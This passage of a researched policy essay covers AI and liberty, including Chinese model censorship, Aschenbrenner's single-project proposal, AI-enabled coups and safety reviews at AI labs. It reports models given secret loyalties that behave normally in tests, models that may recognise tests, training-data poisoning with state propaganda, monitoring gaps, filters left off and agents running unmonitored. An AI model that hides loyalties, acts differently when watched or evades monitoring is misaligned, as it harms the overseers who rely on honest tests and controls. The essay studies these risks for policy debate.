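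The most disputed explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, is among those that have accused DeepSeek of distilling American models. It is unclear how much of China's progress distillation explains. If the answer is most of it, that progress depends heavily on companies in a freer country. Distillation can keep a developer close behind its rivals, but the developer needs other methods to overtake them.

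One restriction on liberty may have helped Chinese AI developers. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, which protected them from a strong competitor. But a government can protect an infant industry by subsidizing its companies or buying their products, without restricting what people may read.

### What censorship costs developers

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require models to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Before releasing a service that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator. The company must also screen its training data and retrain models that produce forbidden content. In 2024, 238 services completed the registration. During a campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that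 the company BaiChuan had given up "questionable data sources".

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, repeating each question 100 times. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan's model declined to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The highest rate for an American model was 2.8 per cent. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

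Training on Chinese text cannot fully explain these results. The Chinese models also declined far more questions than the American ones when Pan and Xu asked in English, and the gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, which declined the fewest questions of the four, came out before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu warn that their comparison can't prove the rules caused the difference, since ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its openness. The models date from 2023 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

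Complying with the rules takes staff and time and deprives developers of some data, with no obvious benefit to them. Pan and Xu did not estimate this burden, but it can't have been crippling, given how close Chinese models are to the frontier. Outside surveillance, the argument that curbs on liberty speed up AI rests on little more than the fact that China has both strict curbs and good AI.

### Can AI replace a free press?

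The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI would remove an old weakness of dictatorships. In the twentieth century, a government that concentrated all information in one place could not make sense of it. Harari thought governments could now collect data on everything people say and do, and use machine learning to work out what they want. He wrote that the old weakness of dictatorships "may become their decisive advantage". On this view, a ruler could learn of hunger or an epidemic without newspapers, and the protective role of democracy would be obsolete.

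Farrell, Newman and Wallace rejected this argument in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), and Farrell restated their case in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). Officials whose careers depend on a figure will falsify it, as Chinese officials did with the harvests of 1958, and a system trained on false figures will produce false results. Such a system can also reinforce its own errors. If software sends more police to a district because of past arrests there, the police will make more arrests, which seem to confirm that the software was right. Residents of a democracy can complain to a newspaper or a court, but people who notice the error in an autocracy may be too frightened to mention it.

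Farrell admitted that the original article offered plausible claims but little proof. His fellow political scientist Eddie Yang provided better evidence. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how Chinese platforms such as WeChat, Weibo and Douyin use AI to find and block sensitive posts. Yang (2025) argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that repression makes such systems less accurate, because people who fear punishment stop writing what they think. The data then lacks the words that angry people would use, so the AI is likely to miss them in a crisis, when a ruler most needs the warning.

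Yang tested this on 10 million Weibo posts, using a model that a Chinese social media company used to rate how politically sensitive posts were. The model was less accurate where there had been more censorship, and training it on more Chinese posts barely helped. Its accuracy improved significantly when Yang added posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter, where they could write more freely. Farrell concluded that authoritarian governments depend on freer countries for accurate information. The accusations of distillation, if true, would show a similar dependence.

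Distorted data also flows in the other direction. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had written or selected, and searched for the same passages in a public collection of web text that developers use for training. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which was 1.64 per cent of the Chinese text and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the matching documents in place.

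The researchers then gave Llama 2, an American open-weight model, extra training on state-scripted articles. After only 6,400 of them, its answers about China's government were more favourable than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect. The retraining also changed the model's answer to whether China is an autocracy from yes to no, with a reference to "people's democracy". A ruler who relied on such a model to learn about his country would get back a version of what his own propaganda department had written.

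Similarly, in a comparison of 37 countries, commercial models gave more favourable answers about a government in its country's own language where the media were less free. This is only a correlation, and it may also reflect differences in how people in each country view their government.

These experiments concern opinions, and none tests whether AI would miss a famine or an epidemic. The nearest evidence is a small case study in *DeepSeek for healthcare* (2026), in which DeepSeek was asked about the Chinese government's past failures in public health and replied that it is important to focus on "the positive achievements". Such a model would be a poor source of warnings for the public, but a government trying to detect an outbreak would use hospital records and laboratory results instead.

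Farrell and colleagues' reply is stronger for information that depends on what people dare to say or report than for physical measurements. Facial recognition works under censorship because people can disguise their opinions more easily than their faces, and satellites can measure crops without relying on local officials' reports. A ruler could also keep an uncensored model for his own use, just as some authoritarian governments run opinion polls that only officials may read. AI could therefore give a determined ruler much better information than Mao had, at least about harvests and deaths.

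Better information would not give a ruler a reason to act on it. Mao revived the Great Leap in 1959 despite warnings, and in January 2020 the government waited six days before telling the public what it knew about Covid-19. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a University of Chicago working paper, models how repression can make this problem worse. Repression makes losing power more dangerous for a dictator, so he prefers loyal subordinates to competent ones, and they are more likely to let him make a disastrous decision. If he also chooses the people who run his AI systems for their loyalty, they will have little reason to bring him bad news.

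One reader of Farrell's essay objected that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 with the help of informants and local reports, and may not need accurate data on public opinion. That may be true if the aim is to stay in power, but the party also stayed in power through the famine, so its survival isn't evidence that its information protects people.

AI could even weaken the remaining pressure on rulers. Some scholars think news of local unrest helps China's central government find out what local officials are hiding, which may be one reason censors often leave such news alone. Unrest can also force a change of policy. In late 2022 the government abandoned zero-Covid within weeks of protests in several cities. If facial recognition prevents protests like these, rulers will lose a source of information and one of their few incentives to correct mistakes.

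## A single government AI project

China's progress has led some Americans to argue that their own government should take charge of AI. The best-known version of this argument is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He predicted that the leading American companies would end up inside one government-led project, which would build superintelligence under military-grade security and leave civilian uses for later. This is among the AI proposals closest to Lee's argument that liberty must wait.

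### Aschenbrenner's case

Aschenbrenner's essays are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can. He expected AGI systems to take over AI research and produce superintelligence soon afterwards. According to Bmann Consulting's *Situational Awareness*, a copy of his chapter summaries, he thought that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that the survival of the free world would depend on who got it first.

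Leopold Aschenbrenner thought private companies could not protect the technology. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) includes his warning that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. Dubach writes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner wanted security as tight as that around the B-21 bomber.

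His other reason was safety. Nobody knows how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Aschenbrenner believed that researchers could solve this problem, but not if they had to rush. *AGI as National Security*, a set of notes on the essays, explains that a country could slow down at the dangerous moment if it led by years rather than months.

*IV. The Project*, the chapter on government control, describes the leading laboratories merging "voluntarily" (quotation marks in the original). Its notes compare the result to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed. Congress would spend trillions of dollars, and allied democracies would join. Civilian uses would come after an initial period focused on national security, as nuclear power came after the bomb.

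The two-year period in which Aschenbrenner expected the leak ended in June 2026, and Chinese models are now less than a year behind. But if distillation helped them catch up, guarding the weights would not have prevented it, because distillation requires only a model's answers. A project's models would be much harder to distil if it sold no access to them, but then no one else could use them.

### Supporters and opponents in 2026

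The idea reached Washington quickly. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that the United States try to reach AGI first through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure such a project, made a stronger claim about spying than Aschenbrenner had. It asserted that China had almost certainly already penetrated every leading American laboratory.

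By late 2026 the loudest call for a takeover came from the left. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (30 October 2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman called for the government to seize the companies because he regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, so three days later he published *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026). He also complains that the industry is embedding itself in the security state, which is where Aschenbrenner wanted to put it. Unless Congress created a new civilian owner, a seizure would complete that process.

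Other politicians want the public to get a share of the money. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the stock of the largest AI companies, paid into a public fund under an independent commission. *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI companies* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports Sanders's estimate that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion and pay for health care, education, housing and direct payments to Americans. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Sanders privately that he supported public ownership of shares, though not half of them. President Trump also spoke warmly of a "partnership with the American public", according to *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership in AI* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026).

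These plans would give the public its share of the wealth during the transition, whereas Aschenbrenner left that step until last. The companies could also go on competing. This undermines the claim that shared benefits have to wait for a secured project, though the plans would do little about theft or safety.

Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes all of this. Thierer counts equity stakes as "soft" nationalisation and argues that officials who own part of an industry will end up choosing which companies and technical approaches survive. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. His objection is weaker against a passive fund than against a merged project, where officials would have to make those choices every day.

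The US government has not adopted the idea of a single AI project. In October 2026 a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, gave itself 120 days to decide how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that at its first official meeting the task force commissioned a study of the risks and discussed no new laws or rules. But the director of national intelligence chairs the task force and a defence undersecretary is a vice chair, so if the government does take more control of AI, security officials will probably hold it.

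### Would one project be safer?

The most careful comparison of one project with several is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. It concludes that the answer is very unclear, but that centralising is probably harmful on balance.

A single government project would end most racing between American companies, though its own teams could still compete with each other. But regulation could also slow such a race, and competition has some benefits for safety. Companies examine each other's systems for faults, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to build safer products where customers can tell the difference.

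The effect on the race with China depends on who speeds up more. Pooling all the West's AI chips should make the American project faster. A longer lead would then give it time to pause before superintelligence, so going faster early on could allow it to go more slowly later. But China might respond by centralising too, and a large government project might be bureaucratic and less inventive. With invented figures:

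| Situation | Months until the US has AGI | Months until China has AGI | US lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several American projects | 24 | 33 | 9 |
| One project, no Chinese response | 18 | 33 | 15 |
| One project, China centralises too | 18 | 24 | 6 |
| The same, but bureaucracy cancels the American gain | 24 | 24 | 0 |

In the third row, the American project has gained six months but still has less time for safety work than before. Even the best row falls well short of the multi-year lead that Aschenbrenner's plan requires. American companies may have better models than they have released, so the real gap with China could be larger than the public one, but nothing suggests that it is several years. A government that has nationalised an industry to beat China will also find it hard to tell voters that the project is stopping for six months.

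Security is a better argument for centralising. One project would have fewer systems to defend than five, more money to defend them with, and access to the government's best protection. It would also be the most valuable target in the world, so China would try harder and sooner to break in. Some weak points, such as the number of employees a spy could recruit, depend on a project's total size, so a merger would not reduce them. Forethought expects centralising to help more against terrorists and small states, which would give up when the task got harder, than against China. The government could also provide or require the same protection at several companies. The case for merging them is much stronger if the government could secure only one, and Forethought's researchers acknowledge that they are not security experts.

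The loss of independent checking is harder to repair. When there are several projects, people outside each one know enough about the technology to recognise a dangerous shortcut, and their employers gain by exposing it. In a single secret project, almost everyone with that knowledge works for the same organisation and needs its permission to speak. The Chinese officials who hid the true harvest figures in 1959 were in a similar position.

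Still, several projects also mean several chances of disaster. Suppose that five companies each have a 5 per cent chance of building a system that escapes human control, and that one such system is enough for a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company fails is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23 per cent

A single project could then be four times as dangerous as any one company and still be slightly safer than all five together. This is the best argument for the effectiveness premise, because it works even if officials are no wiser than executives. But it depends on the companies' risks being independent. If all five use the same methods, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the total risk stays closer to 5 per cent. The companies do train similar models in similar ways, so the total risk probably lies between 5 per cent and the figure for independent risks.

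The case for a single project also depends heavily on how likely one thinks AI is to escape control. Forethought's researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control below 10 per cent, so even a perfect project would reduce that risk by less than 10 percentage points, and it might add several points to the risk of dictatorship. Someone who puts the chance at 50 per cent has far more to gain from the project and could reasonably accept a greater political danger.

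Some arrangements fall between the two extremes. A central body could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share the models with private companies to adapt and sell. Or the companies could stay separate but need the central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The effectiveness premise requires a single project to do better than these arrangements too, and nobody has shown that it would.

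### AI-enabled coups

A government project would put superintelligence under the control of the president or whoever runs the project for him. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how people in such a position could abuse it. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally in every test but later helps its hidden master seize power, perhaps after the armed forces have adopted it. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to a system that plans and hacks better than anything its opponents have.

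According to Forethought, a single project would make all of these easier. No rival in the West would have comparable systems, and the project would have no commercial reason to sell its best ones. Fewer outside experts would be able to find a secret loyalty. The project would also work closely with the White House, merging two centres of power into one.

Nobody has yet attempted a coup of this kind, so the argument that it is a danger relies on reasoning about what future systems could do. But accepting the motive premise means trusting unknown future leaders, including those who win office or promotion after the project has begun. Lee and Mahbubani misjudged Fujimori even though they could observe him in office.

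Aschenbrenner replied that it would be far more reckless to leave such power to the head of a private company, who might himself become able to overthrow the government. Gibbons, who opposes the Manhattan Project analogy, shares the worry about executives and notes that single individuals already decide whether to release AI models that could eventually harm millions. An elected president at least answers to voters. But if there were several AI companies, a plotter in one would face the others' AI and a government still independent of them all.

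Aschenbrenner also trusted the constitution. Dubach quotes him as writing that American checks and balances "have held for over 200 years". They held because officers, officials and judges were willing to obey the law over a superior's wishes, and because presidents could not govern without such people.

### Why rulers have needed other people

South Korea and Taiwan regained their liberties from rulers who still depended on their populations. Every past dictator has needed soldiers to fight for him, officials to carry out his orders and workers to produce what he taxes, and any of them can refuse. In Manila in February 1986, troops sent by Ferdinand Marcos would not fire on the crowds protecting a group of rebel soldiers, and he fled the country within days. In Moscow in August 1991, a coup collapsed after an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament.

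Officials usually refuse more quietly, by delaying an order, warning its target or telling a reporter. Workers can strike, and even when they don't, a government that depends on taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. Rulers' dependence on officials and workers has often failed to protect people, including China's villagers in 1959. But it gives rulers something to lose, and it is the main reason growth could be expected to bring democracy.

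AI that can do these jobs would weaken the check long before it replaced everyone. A ruler who needs 100,000 armed men to hold a capital must rely on many who have doubts, but if drones and software reduce the number to 5,000, he can pick the most loyal. AI will probably replace office workers first, since their work needs only software, and soldiers later, because their work is also physical and requires machines. Workers lose their leverage when the state can fund itself from the output of AI systems instead of from wages. A promise to restore liberty would then depend almost entirely on the goodwill of the person who made it.

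AI systems could in principle refuse unlawful orders too, perhaps more reliably than frightened conscripts. But they would keep refusing only as long as the people in charge of training wanted them to. The head of a single project might be able to retrain a model in secret, which a general cannot do with every soldier in an army he distrusts.

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes both this danger and its opposite. It draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that free societies live in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. AGI could push a country out on either side. A government with cheap surveillance and automated officials could become a "despotic Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the all-powerful state. Or companies and private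 groups could gain so much power from AGI that the government can no longer enforce its laws, leaving an "absent Leviathan".

Bullock and colleagues describe how despotism could develop through ordinary administration. Officials who decide on benefits, inspections or arrests use their own judgement, so they can make exceptions or balk at cruel instructions. When an AI system takes over these decisions, whoever configures it exercises that judgement instead. Bullock and colleagues also show why this change may be slow. In one government's trial of fraud-detection software, the model correctly identified fraudulent companies, and inspectors confirmed that the companies did not exist. The tax department still responded late and inconsistently because it had no procedure for acting on the warnings.

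Supporters of a single project can fairly cite the danger of an absent Leviathan, a state too weak to keep order. If every militia and criminal gang could use an AGI without limits, few people would have much liberty left. A single project moves the country away from that danger but towards a despotic Leviathan, a state too strong for society to control. Bullock and colleagues recommend staying in the corridor between the two, with privacy-protecting technology, human oversight inside agencies and rules that adapt as AI improves.

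### Would superintelligence end liberal democracy?

Some writers on AI risk argue that superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, even if a democracy built it and it did exactly what its owners wanted. In their view, liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which nobody can defeat everyone else. Suppose the head of a government AI programme decides to keep power. If the president orders the army to capture the data centres, a superintelligence could defeat the army. Congress can pass a law that transfers control, but the programme head can ignore it. Free elections would then continue only as long as he allowed them.

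There are two ways to avoid the argument's conclusion. One is for AI to improve slowly and be widely available, so that each new generation may be too weak to overpower all the copies of the one before. This requires giving powerful AI to people who may misuse it. The other is to build a superintelligence that refuses to violate people's liberties. The law would have to require outside audits of its training while the developers could still be forced to obey. And if the developers got its principles wrong, nobody could correct the system, because it would refuse any order to abandon them.

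A superintelligence might let whoever controls it rule without the cooperation of thousands of people. Critics reply that Robert Oppenheimer did not use the atomic bomb to seize Washington, although it could have defeated any domestic opponent, and that officials would see a superintelligence coming and take control before its makers could act. Both points have some force, since most people who run large government programmes have no wish to overthrow the state. But someone who seized power with an atomic bomb would still need thousands of people to collect taxes and make arrests, and early intervention by officials would change only who controls the superintelligence.

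The argument is weaker as a forecast, because it assumes one system far ahead of all others, and several superintelligences of similar strength might hold each other back. A single national project would make that assumption more likely to hold. Even if the project stayed loyal to the American constitution, more than 95 per cent of humanity would still have no vote in American elections. They would be waiting for a say in decisions, though nobody had promised them one.

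### Powers that governments have given back

Democracies have taken emergency powers and later given them up. During the Second World War, Britain's Parliament postponed the general election by extending its own life one year at a time, so the country held none between 1935 and 1945. Two months after Germany surrendered, voters removed Winston Churchill from office. The United States closed its wartime censorship office in 1945. Courts have also enforced limits on emergency powers. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills, as he had done during the Korean War, and he gave them back.

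End dates have a mixed record. New Zealand's Covid restrictions ended, while Hungary's government repeatedly cited new reasons to declare an emergency. The US Congress put expiry dates on several new surveillance powers in 2001, renewed the powers repeatedly, and let three lapse in 2020.

Supporters of a single project cite the Manhattan Project more than any other precedent. In 1946 Congress voted to transfer the atomic programme from the army to a civilian commission, overseen by a joint congressional committee, and in 1954 it allowed private companies to build reactors. The public thus got civilian nuclear power within a decade, but not control of the weapons. More than eighty years after Hiroshima, the president can still order a nuclear attack on his sole authority, a policy that Gibbons notes makes most Americans uncomfortable. Governments could hand over the reactors while keeping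 the bombs, but a similar separation would be much harder with superintelligence, because the same model could both design medicines and plan a coup.

In each case where a government gave power back, it still needed the people who received that power. Churchill could not have stayed in office without civil servants and soldiers, many of whom had just voted against him. Courts, end dates and legislative oversight could work for an AI project too, as long as they take effect while its leaders still depend on others.

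### Making the promise credible

A promise to restore liberty later would be believable only if people outside the project had the means to enforce it. Forethought's researchers and others who study AI-enabled coups have suggested many of the measures this would require.

- **An end date that is hard to extend.** The project's special powers should lapse unless the legislature votes for them again, and each extension should need a larger majority than the last. Singapore's detention orders show how little an expiry date means when the government alone can renew it.
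- **Capable AI outside the project.** Forethought suggests making a leading developer offer cheap access to nearly its best models. It could also have to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Courts, legislators and rival developers would then have AI strong enough to check the project's work. The cost is a greater risk of theft and misuse.
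- **A narrow mandate.** The project could train and test models but not sell them to the public, and the law could bar it from political lobbying, advertising and investing in media companies.
- **Independent inspectors.** They would need to see how the project trains its models, look for secret loyalties, and report to Congress and the courts without the project's permission.
- **AI that refuses to help with a coup.** The rules for this would have to be public, and no single official should be able to change them.

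A law that takes effect only once superintelligence exists may come too late for anyone to enforce, so inspectors and outside access would have to be in place before the project pulled far ahead. Sharing models conflicts with the secrecy that is supposed to justify the project, but a government that refuses to share them for security reasons removes one of the strongest guarantees that the secrecy will end.

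Aschenbrenner relied on the existing constitution and gave no date for the end of the national security period. Sanders's independent commission would oversee a fund that shares profits but does not control what the models do. When Forethought reviewed the question, it had seen no plan for checks and balances that was nearly robust enough, and it asked what would stop a hugely powerful project from ignoring them.

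An international project would give other governments a direct interest in making sure the United States keeps its commitments. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores the idea, and its *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English. The draft makes the proposal more concrete than most on this scale, though Forethought describes the work as unfinished and does not plan to continue it. Governments that could agree on such a treaty could perhaps also agree to halt the development of superintelligence.

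## Safety warnings inside AI companies

More experts would remain independent if the leading AI companies stayed separate than if they were merged into one secret project, but each company would still control most of the evidence about its own models. A reporter who suspects a famine can visit the villages to check, but can't watch a model being trained, and the company chooses which of its test results to publish.

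Sen's explanation of why democracies avoid famine assumes that news of hunger reaches voters. At a frontier AI developer, someone first has to notice a problem and be willing to report it. Other people then have to believe the warning, it has to reach somebody with the power to act, and that person has to expect a penalty for ignoring it. Suppose that each of these five steps succeeds four times in five. The chance that a warning leads to action is then

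0.8⁵ = 33 per cent

Making one of the steps perfectly reliable raises the overall chance only to 41 per cent. The figures are invented, and in practice the steps affect each other, since an employee who expects her managers to ignore her may not speak up. But a law that only protected whistleblowers, for example, would achieve little.

### What reviewers found at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its *Risk Report* (2026), a long assessment of whether its models could cause a catastrophe. It covers misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend), the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. On misalignment, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its tests were very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment. It expected its safeguards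 to prevent most of the harm from any misalignment that remained. It also conceded that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make good behaviour during tests weaker evidence.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A model that is safe only because it is weak becomes less safe as it improves. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

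Anthropic had also left some examples out of the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful reader of the published report would have been too reassured. To its credit, Anthropic did not use its right to veto the review or remove parts of it. But the public learned about the weaker monitoring only because the company allowed METR to publish.

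That spring, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people in the company used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the claim based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

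Some faults go unnoticed for a long time even when nobody is hiding them. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that these filters were off for eleven months in conversations with contractors, about 133 million exchanges in all. The fault lasted that long even though Anthropic's staff had no reason for fear comparable to that of local officials in China in 1959, who knew that people were starving and were afraid to say so.

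Anthropic disclosed this fault itself, along with others that it could have kept quiet. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several of them. Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during one production training run, and on another occasion AI agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. These admissions make Anthropic look careless beside companies that publish less, although those companies may have just as many faults. METR also found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring during a test, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

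### The autumn resignations

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". His posts had 169 million views within five days, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), a post on a technology blog.

Coxon thought the companies' safety work was genuine but not enough to withstand the pressure of competition. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought researchers could see the dangers and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone. He revealed no hidden incident and had not seen Anthropic compromise safety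 to keep ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would.

Senior colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, another research leader there, said the more senior employees were generally more worried. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

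Employees at Anthropic could therefore voice a very grave warning, and their chief executive, Amodei, largely believed it. But he planned to keep building, under more outside scrutiny and with measures to control the pace across the industry. His reason is that if one careful company stops, less careful ones will take the lead. Every company can give the same reason, so they may all continue even if they all believe the warning. In China, Peng Dehuai lost his post for much milder criticism, and Mao's campaign afterwards silenced other officials. Anthropic's staff have far more freedom to speak, but the company's leaders still decide whether to continue.

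Critics suspect that talk of extinction is a kind of advertising, because it makes the product sound powerful and could bring regulation that suits the largest companies. Coxon had less to gain from this than most. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, as he told Axios for *Scoop* (2026). Giving up those shares is evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right about the danger.

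By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Robinson was probably better placed than Coxon to know what the published reports left out, but his judgement of the culture and OpenAI's assurance are both too general for an outsider to check.

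Resignation also leaves one fewer person inside the company who can report what happens there. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged employees who care about safety to leave in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). If many of them do, the companies may struggle to recruit and have to slow down. But the people who remain will be those least inclined to look for problems, and a former employee's knowledge is soon out of date. An employee who can still get a fault corrected or put a warning on record may do more good by staying.

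Contracts can silence even former employees. Until 2024, OpenAI used exit agreements to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI abandoned the practice after the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed it in Vox. The press could expose this practice more easily than a flaw in a model's training because it could be reported from documents and understood without technical knowledge.

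### The case for secrecy

Some findings are dangerous to publish. A thief can use a precise description of a gap in a company's monitoring to get through it. A detailed account of how someone bypassed a biological-weapons filter could help others do the same. Developers also train new models on text from the internet, so a future model might learn how to avoid detection from a published guide to their monitoring.

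In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives commercial sensitivity as another reason, mentioning information about computing power and training. This reason is harder to judge. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it didn't want to help other developers move faster. If a faster race makes a catastrophe more likely, this secrecy protects everyone. It also protects Anthropic's business, and a reader who can't see the missing passages can't tell which motive mattered more.

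The reason for secrecy is often temporary. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software commonly tell the manufacturer privately, give it about 90 days to repair the flaw, and then publish. Similarly, an AI company could publicly describe a gap in its monitoring after closing it. Some AI flaws have no known repair, and a fixed deadline for publishing these would be reckless. The company could still say that a serious flaw exists and when it will next review its decision to withhold the details.

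### Confidential review

An independent reviewer can read material that the public can't and report whether the company's conclusions are sound. METR has done this for Anthropic since at least 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compared the full report with the redacted one and judged the redactions justified on balance. By March 2026, METR was judging redactions by four set criteria (METR 2026). METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak.

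Reviewers can also compare companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR confidential access for a pilot study of the danger of AI agents inside the companies operating outside human control. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, with a few exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Eight months later, most of the best evidence on Anthropic's research was missing from the public account. Secrecy may become a larger obstacle as AI does more of the research, because the evidence of danger is then also valuable to competitors.

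On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it would give a METR team access like an employee's. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), the editor of a Japanese news site, reported that the team has six members, can use nearly the same tools as Anthropic's risk assessors and can publish its risk analysis without a company veto. The wider access fixes one weakness of the earlier review, for which METR saw only the company's internal report. Reviewers who can search a company's records can find problems that the company missed or chose not to mention.

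The greater access led to a sharper finding within weeks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research. Without access to private data, METR would have had much less basis for questioning the company about the threshold.

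Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has admitted that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many METR staff from auditing Anthropic. He also considers the team too small, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR.

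The charge of dependence is only partly convincing. METR has repeatedly published criticism that embarrassed Anthropic, which a dependent reviewer probably would not have done. But it has agreed every time in 2026 that the risk was low, and nobody outside can tell how willing it would be to say otherwise. Gyges is clearly right about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, and they can order it to change its practices. METR can only publish its opinion and hope that somebody acts on it.

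### What three state laws would reveal

American states have begun to require some of this disclosure. The main duties apply to companies that train the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| Law | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect certain whistleblowers | January 2026 |
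| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year | Audits from 2028 |

The New York dates come from *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers, and the Illinois dates come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

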